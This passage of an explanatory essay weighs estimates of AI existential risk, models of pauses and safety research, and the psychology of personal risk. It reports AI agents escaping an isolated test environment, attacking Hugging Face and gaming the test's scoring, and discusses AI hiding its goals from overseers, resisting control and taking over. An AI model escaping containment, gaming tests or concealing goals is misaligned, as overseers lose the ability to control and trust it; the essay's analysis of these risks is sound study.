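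Some questions from the 2022 tournament have now resolved. FRI found in 2025 that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

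This record is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. FRI found no clear link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. AI's unexpected success at a mathematics contest is evidence that capable AI is coming sooner than people thought, but it doesn't show whether anyone will be able to control it.

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has repeatedly surveyed experts about AI's progress and effects since 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, this is much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies expect. So even experts who agreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be could give different odds of catastrophe in the next decade.

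### The conditions behind a number

In September 2026, several researchers at AI companies publicly gave personal estimates of the odds. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports Geoffrey Hinton's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the two estimates from forecasting groups.

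| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | none stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none stated | none stated |
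| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | catastrophe | the period of rapid AI takeoff | development at full speed |
| Samotsvety Forecasting | 25% | takeover by misaligned AI | by 2100 | none stated |

A conditional estimate can be much higher than the same person's overall estimate. Suppose someone accepts Williams's 70% but thinks there is a 50% chance of effective regulation, which would cut the risk to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%.

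The definition of the event can matter as much as the condition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, at 46%. That figure comes from a 2023 post, where he gave it as the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die within those ten years at 20%.

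Other surveys use "catastrophe" for something much smaller than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

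Self-selected groups also tend to give higher numbers. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies, including Irving. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. These people may know more than outsiders about the newest systems, but we can't tell from their numbers what a typical employee thinks.

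### Building an estimate from steps

A person can divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of naming a single figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He estimated each step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened, and all of the steps have to happen by 2070.

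| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI with advanced skills that makes plans and understands the strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
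| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The product is sensitive to small changes. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. A long chain also tends to produce a low answer, because cautious people avoid figures like 95% even when a step is nearly certain. Six steps at 80% come to 26%, while six at 95% come to 74%. It is also easy to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The fifth step may sound far-fetched on its own, but by that point AI systems have already escaped control and done a trillion dollars of damage. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, and leaves out others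 such as people using AI to build a weapon.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive AI. AI would destroy humanity only if all four failed. In the first two, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because research hits a technical barrier or because people ban it. In the other two, AI does become that powerful, but its goals leave humanity alive or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

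Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, gets a p(doom) of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A 10% chance for each gives 66%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%.

One mistake in using this method is to treat the four failures as independent. An AI that hides its real goals from the people training it would probably also hide them from the people overseeing it. If the first three stories each fail with probability 50%, but oversight fails 90% of the time rather than 50% once the AI's goals are bad, p(doom) rises from 6% to 11%. Oversight would also have to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. With a 1% chance of failure each year, it would more likely than not fail within a century. The result will be too high, though, if the list leaves out some way of surviving.

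### The case for near-certain catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They think humanity could survive by not building it. Soares told Scripps News that he meant "literally everyone on the planet" and considered this the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

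Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI systems. Engineers don't write an AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different actions once the system was powerful enough to do things it couldn't do before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants, yet people went on to invent contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with goals unrelated to human welfare would have uses for the resources people live on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. It would win because it would be far more capable than they are. Engineers can practise only on weaker systems, and after the first serious failure with a stronger one they would have no chance to learn from it and try again.

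This is a strong argument that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good goals, but a weaker one for near-certain death. The condition rules out two of the four survival stories, the technical barrier and the ban, which leaves good goals and oversight. For the chance of death to be 95%, each of these must have about a 97.5% chance of failing. Yet a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, because doing so would take few of its resources. Systems might also become dangerous gradually enough for researchers to notice and correct failures, perhaps with help from other AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to these points, but near-certainty requires all of those answers to be almost certainly right.

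### The case for a negligible risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, as putting the odds of catastrophe at less than 0.01%. LeCun thinks that language models, which learn mainly from text, understand too little of the physical world and plan too badly to reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. He expects engineers to give future systems goals and guardrails that the systems can't override, and to improve these safeguards over time, much as decades of work made jet engines reliable.

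His doubts about language models are mostly about timing and method. If he is right, the danger comes later, from a different design, and he hopes to build such a design himself. The argument about domination is more important, but an AI could resist control without wanting power if control interfered with its task. The comparison with jet engines assumes that people survive the early failures.

Even slight doubt would also raise an estimate as low as 0.01%. If LeCun were 99% sure of his case and put the risk at 5% if he were wrong, his overall estimate would be about 0.06%.

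Other sceptics question whether anyone has described a workable way for AI to kill everybody. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, pointed out that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one mistake can ruin the process. Xing's point is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could start a deadly plague, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, because it could learn from failed attempts or, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests, trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

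### Why the mean matters more than the median

Someone who finds both cases partly convincing might put half of her credence on a risk of 0.1% and half on 20%. Her probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%. An expected-value calculation uses this average because it weights each possibility by how likely she thinks it is. The median is of almost no use here, since any figure between 0.1% and 20% has half of her credence on either side.

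In surveys the mean is higher than the median because a minority gives very high answers. The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' answers probably reflect the published surveys, so they aren't independent evidence. The choice between mean and median can determine whether a policy is justified. In the last section, a long halt was worth its cost only if the risk was above 10%. The median of the latest survey is exactly 10%, while the mean of 18.3% would give the halt a net benefit of about $140 trillion.

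It makes sense for someone to adopt the survey mean as her own estimate only if she thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and she may have good reason to trust some more than others. But even if the 90% of researchers who didn't reply to the latest survey would all have answered zero, the median would be zero and the mean would still be almost 2%, well above the 0.3% threshold for the $1 trillion programme.

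An average estimate of risk can hide a wide range of possibilities. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced each single probability in Carlsmith's steps with a range of estimates from people who follow the subject. He then repeatedly multiplied random draws from those ranges. Most results were low and a few were very high. He summarised them with a geometric mean, which gives much less weight to high values, and got a risk of about 1.6%. For the credence split between 0.1% and 20%, a geometric mean would give 1.4% instead of 10%. The geometric mean is the wrong average for deciding what to spend, but his picture of many fairly safe worlds and a few very dangerous ones is useful.

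A smaller example shows why. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%.

| Steps at 80% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.8% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 3.2% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 12.8% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 51.2% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, and just over half of it comes from the last row. A government that knew only the mean would approve the halt, for an expected net benefit of about $43 trillion. But in half the cases the risk is too low to justify the halt, and halting would lose more than $100 trillion. If the government could learn which case was true before deciding, it would halt only when the risk was 12.8% or more, and its expected net benefit would be about $105 trillion. On these illustrative figures, research that revealed the true risk would be worth around $60 trillion.

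### What the events of 2026 add

AI has improved quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions systems that have answered mathematical questions open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. According to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

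This mainly affects the first of Carlsmith's steps. If people are now certain to be able to build such systems by 2070, his product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. It can go much higher only if the probability of a later step rises too. Fast progress might raise one by leaving less time for safety research. If it raised the third step from 40% to 60%, the product would be about 12%.

The intrusions by AI agents are more direct evidence about whether people can control AI. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to game it.

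People who fear loss of control are worried that nobody had told the agents to do this, and that it required no hatred of people or hunger for power. Their behavior also weakens LeCun's assurance about guardrails, at least for current designs. But the agents pursued a narrow goal, they killed nobody, and people found out and could respond. Escaping from a test also falls short of what FRI's participants were looking for, which was AI that could support itself and avoid being shut down.

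How far this should change a person's estimate depends on how much more likely she thinks such an attack is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If she started at 10% and thinks it twice as likely, her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If she thinks it only a fifth more likely, she should move to about 12%. Someone who expected incidents of this kind either way, or who thinks they will frighten companies into being careful, has no reason to raise her estimate. Christiano has become more worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gave no percentage.

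Developers' own safety assessments usually test whether a particular model can do particular dangerous things, such as help someone make a weapon. They don't give a probability of extinction. Hubinger's 10% was his personal view, and Anthropic hasn't adopted it. He later said that the risk from the models now available is low, but that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to find one. A company can therefore honestly report a low risk from every model it has released while the head of its alignment research expects a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because that estimate is about systems it hasn't built yet.

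## What delay and safety work would buy

Two people can agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and still disagree about whether to delay superintelligence by a year. Suppose the first thinks researchers could use the year to halve the risk, a reduction of 10 percentage points, and the second thinks they would remove only a fiftieth of it, or 0.4 points. At current death rates, about 0.8% of people will die during that year. If a successful launch would have saved them, the delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.6% of the world's people in expectation, so the first person should support it and the second should oppose it.

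For a one-year delay to save more of the people now alive than it lets die, the launch rule implies that it must remove nearly 80% of the risk if the risk is 1%, 15% if it is 5%, 7% if it is 10%, and 3% if it is 20%. A high p(doom) can therefore justify a delay even if the safety research goes badly, but a low one can justify it only if the research works extremely well. These figures assume that superintelligence would prevent every ordinary death. If it would prevent only half of them, the required shares would halve. Anyone who counts future generations in full would accept a delay that removed a far smaller share of the risk.

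Delay also reduces output. If AI would raise US growth from 2% a year to 10%, as in Jones's model, a one-year delay would leave output about $2.5 trillion lower in the first year, and the gap would widen after that. Lowering the risk to all American lives by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion at $10 million per life. The lost output would take about nine years to reach that total, or longer with discounting.

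### A model of safety research

Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year of safety research would remove. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what would follow from different guesses. Gan models an AI company that divides its compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. The modelled period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, it lasts 18 months, with half of the progress in the last three because better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

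The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate, here the chance per month, is

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability for a month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 halves the danger from all later models.

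Slower development raises the total state hazard, because each model runs for longer. The company still takes the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't fall. Going slower therefore helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to make up for the added hazard.

### Where the 75% comes from

Gan assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He takes the figure from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers its numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, independent assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% at full speed and think it would fall to around 40% if the government capped the risk each company could run, with the United States still ahead of China.

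Gan sets the productivity of safety research by asking how fast researchers would have to learn for the cap to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the very start, with safety research continuing as usual. To get that reduction, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger, so a year removes 64%. The model can't be evidence that a 12-month pause works, because Gan built that result into it. It is useful for seeing how much the results change if the research goes worse.

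The table shows the risk that remains after a 12-month pause, using his formula for this pause with lower values for productivity and starting risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk starts at 75% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 40% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Half | 57% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| A quarter | 67% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Zero | 76% | 10.2% | 5.1% |

With a starting risk of 5%, the ordinary deaths during the pause offset about 0.7 percentage points of risk reduction. The pause is still worthwhile if safety work is a quarter as productive as assumed, since it removes a full point of risk. If safety work is a tenth as productive, the pause would remove only 0.4 points and lead to more deaths than it prevented.

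### When a 12-month pause helps

In Gan's model, pausing for another month lowers the total danger when

knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead > danger of waiting for the month

At the start, a pause helps a lot because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all of the danger is still to come. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds and disappears just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to run, and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

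The effect of a pause also depends on how the company uses the freed compute. If it moves the compute from capability research into safety research, researchers learn about twice as fast, and a pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If it uses all its compute for customers, researchers learn at half the usual speed.

Bostrom advises pausing late, once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study. Gan tests the assumptions behind that advice. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the last ones, it is best to pause in month two, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting helps noticeably only if both are true. The best pause then starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

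A government could also accept a year's delay from a rule other than a pause. The table gives Gan's estimates of how many percentage points each rule would cut from the 75% risk. A minus sign means the risk rises. The third rule causes no delay, and the others delay progress by at most 12 months.

| Rule | Productivity as assumed | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | 59 | 35 | 15 |
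| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 | 35 | 21 |
| More safety research, using customers' compute | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Cap on the monthly risk | 11 | −21 | −25 |
| AI research may use only older models | 7 | −6 | −12 |

The third row is the best argument for safety work without delay. Its rule achieves half as much as the best rules and reduces service to customers. The cap on monthly risk does badly when research is weak because the company has to slow down so much that the risk, though low each month, lasts for years. This can add up to more risk than a higher monthly level over a shorter period.

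That result depends partly on Gan's choice to keep the full-speed risk at 75% whatever the productivity. If he instead keeps the danger of the models fixed, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%. The original cap then lowers that risk by about five percentage points but causes a delay of almost 33 months.

### Promising both safety and speed

Politicians may want to promise limits on both danger and delay. Gan works out when they could keep both promises. He allows a total hazard of about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and a delay of at most 12 months.

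Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's compute, so they would need at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could satisfy both promises.

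He also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company does only safety research for a year, while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

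If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a cheaper version would cost customers only 4.1%. Better evidence about productivity would save a lot of money, even if it didn't speed up the research.

### What rivals do to a pause

The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. That is longer than the American lead of about four to eight months because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and using American methods, and China would run out of things to copy as it caught up.

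Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds this rival to his model, in which the country behind gets 81% of its early progress from copying. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. A joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three.

These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using its AI to defend the world. If the other country still has to get through its own dangerous period, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%, and a one-year pause by the leader alone leaves 94%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer affects the risk far more than an extra year of pausing would.

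A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding compute, so a country that secretly resumed research later in the pause would catch up faster. In the model, catching up takes 12 months if the country resumes at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must pay for more intensive monitoring.

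Gan turns this into a bargaining problem. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time removes the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating. As the time available to respond shrinks, a 32% chance of catching cheating costs more to achieve. After 18.9 months, it costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

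| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never |

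Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. When he replaces the risks behind those payoffs with the much higher ones from his own model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught its rival cheating, and the rival would know this. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the agreement stops being worthwhile almost immediately, because the countries have less to gain from it.

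Agreements that let compute accumulate become harder to enforce over time. This reason for the time limit is better supported than the date itself, and it is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's own plan, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, an agreement that also froze the amount of compute would remove the time limit, though inspectors would then have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden research.

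### Waiting to learn

Besides giving researchers time to make AI safer, delay can give people time to find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster that people can't fully reverse, because some industries that have adopted it can't go back. In the model, society learns about the risk over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If the damage would grow with the technology's power, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt it too fast.

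An example shows why irreversible harm matters so much. Suppose a technology would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for 30 years if it is safe, but has a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 100 units. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or 4, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If two years of study would show for certain whether the technology is safe, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 28, or 22.4, because people would launch it only if it was safe.

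If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 2.4, and launching now is better. Launching now is also better if people could undo the harm at a loss of 1, since they could try the technology and withdraw it if it failed. Waiting is therefore better only if people can't undo the harm and can learn about it without causing it. Learning about it safely is difficult for superintelligence, because a year without serious harm from today's models is only weak evidence that much stronger ones will be safe.

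Governments can prepare to delay AI development without delaying it yet. *Radical Optionality* argues that safer development doesn't have to be slower, and that some policies would lower the risk with little effect on innovation. It recommends avoiding overregulation for now while building governments' ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This approach gives up little and suits people who doubt the danger. Its weakness is that the need may become clear too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed one dangerous milestone, it may already have passed worse ones.

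### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. One danger he lists is a compute overhang, in which chips accumulate during the pause and companies can advance much faster than before once it ends. The AI Futures Project shares this worry about international agreements, and its plan for one includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the agreement collapses.

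In Gan's model, an overhang can reduce risk. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. If the pause starts in month 15, the risk rises by nearly eight points. But he assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the monthly danger of each step. If faster development made every step more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit or even increase the risk.

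Gan finds that when a rival is racing, some rules that make the leading country safer make the world less safe. A cap on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that AI research may use only older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader down late, when the rival has time to catch up, with equally dangerous systems and less safety research. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

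The AI Futures Project still thinks the United States should slow down alone if it has to. China might follow, since it wants safe AI too, and American companies could speed up again if it didn't. Slower American progress would also leave less for China to copy or steal. The group says American companies can't currently protect their models from foreign government spies, so if the United States won the race, China might get the same capability soon afterwards. A pause that gave the companies time to improve security could even lengthen the American lead. These replies are reasonable for a delay of up to a year, but they give little support to a longer one.

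Companies could also evade the rules. During a pause they might prepare training data for later, pass off capability research as safety research, or deliberately make their models do badly in tests. The group's main answer is to have companies publish the code and results of the safety research they must do, so that any company that cheated would be helping its competitors. The group admits that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

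The last set of problems is political. A cap on risk depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies will press them for low estimates, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. Limits on compute are cruder but harder to abuse, because auditors can check them and they apply to every company equally. The group considers a cap on risk the best rule if assessors apply it competently, since it lets companies move quickly when that is safe. Gan's results are less favourable to the cap, at least in the form he models, where a company can meet it only by slowing down. The group expects companies to also meet it in other ways, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing safer designs.

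### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development. People with very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe could sign the letter, because it gives no estimate and requests the means to slow down, not a pause of any particular length.

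Amodei was more specific about time in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers an extra year or two to work on making AI safe, understanding how it works inside, and testing it. He added that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with models from a few years earlier. Gan points out that this is a reason for optimism but doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

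However, a delay may not need to remove much of the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose Amodei's earlier estimate of 10–25% is the chance that everyone dies. To save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, a one-year delay would have to remove 7% of the risk if the chance is 10%, and a little over 2% if it is 25%. Gan's 12-month pause would remove about 7% of the risk even if safety research were only a tenth as productive as he assumes. The pause would then save about as many lives as it lost if the chance is 10%, and clearly more if it is 25%.

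The members of the AI Futures Project are confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think slowing down sharply today would also clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them support trying moderate limits now, including a rule that companies spend 5–20% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. If companies followed such a rule for a year or two, outsiders could see how much safety research a given amount of compute produces.

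## Why personal stakes affect whether people take the risk seriously

Someone can believe that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone without thinking of it as a 1% chance that she will die. Psychologists have studied whether seeing a risk as personal changes people's attention or actions, but mostly with issues other than AI. Whether it should change them is a separate question, because a danger doesn't become more likely when people notice that it includes them.

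### A 1% risk for one person

Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over those years. Each person's yearly risk is then about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is about 0.011% of a population of 340 million, so the yearly AI risk would be roughly nine times the risk of dying on the road.

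The comparison with death from all causes depends on age. The table uses American death rates for 2023 from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

| Age | Man's chance of dying within a year | Woman's chance | AI risk of 0.1% as a share of the man's | As a share of the woman's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013% | 0.010% | 8 times | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.04% | 81% | 2.3 times |
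| 40 | 0.31% | 0.16% | 32% | 61% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 9% | 14% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2% | 2% |

A 40-year-old woman has a 2.1% chance of dying before she is 50, and the AI risk would raise this to about 3.1%. Her life expectancy would fall by about four and a half months. If she has a ten-year-old child, the same AI risk is eight to ten times the child's yearly risk of dying from everything else.

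The personal risk varies widely with the estimate used. A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 1% a year, which is a 59-year-old man's annual chance of dying from any cause. The median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to about 0.005% a year, less than half the annual risk of dying in a road accident.

The even yearly rate is also a simplification, because today's systems probably couldn't kill everyone and most of a ten-year risk would therefore fall in the later years. The figures count only deaths, so they leave out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

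### How people weigh arguments that affect them

Personal relevance is the degree to which people think an issue affects their own lives and those of people close to them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment in which 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded message. It argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Half the students read that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half read that it would come in ten years.

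The researchers also varied the arguments and the supposed source. Some students heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and other evidence, while others heard eight weak ones based on opinions and anecdotes. Some believed the message came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others believed a high-school class had written it. The table gives the students' average support for the exam afterwards, in standard deviations. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

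| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with weak ones, and the source made almost no difference. When it couldn't, strong arguments raised support by only about 0.3, and an expert source raised it by about 0.7. Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern: more involved participants changed their minds more after hearing six arguments than after hearing fewer, however likable the speaker was, while less involved participants responded to likability. Petty and colleagues considered this weaker evidence, because people may be impressed by the number of arguments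 without thinking about any of them.

Personal relevance didn't make the Missouri students more favourable to the exam overall. Average support across the four messages was 0.07 for next year's exam and −0.03 for the distant one. A weak message from an expert was less persuasive when the exam would affect the students themselves. If the result carries over to AI, telling people that their own lives are at stake should make a good argument more persuasive and a bad one less so.

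It may also explain why some warnings about AI fade so quickly. The best-known one, from May 2023, is a single sentence about the risk of extinction, signed by a long list of eminent people. It gives no argument, so its influence depends almost entirely on who signed it. Such an appeal should work best on people who don't feel affected. But Petty and colleagues cite research in which opinions formed from such cues tended to be shorter-lived and to predict later behaviour less well than opinions based on arguments.

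The experiment was too small to support strong conclusions, with around 18 students in each of its eight groups. It measured opinions just after the recording, but not later behaviour. The ten-year delay also meant the exam wouldn't affect the students at all, because they would have graduated by then. But most people alive today will still be alive in ten years, so a catastrophe then would affect them even if it feels remote.

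### Victims now and people later

Appeals to humanity's future also face the difficulty that most people don't think about extinction as Parfit did. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave people a version of his comparison with three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the one from 80% to 100%. Anyone who chose the second step considered extinction uniquely bad.

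Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if anyone survived.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
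| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of the catastrophe and tend to overlook the generations that would never exist. A few sentences about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people seem not to have considered the long term before. Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder, though only 28 of them answered the version without one.

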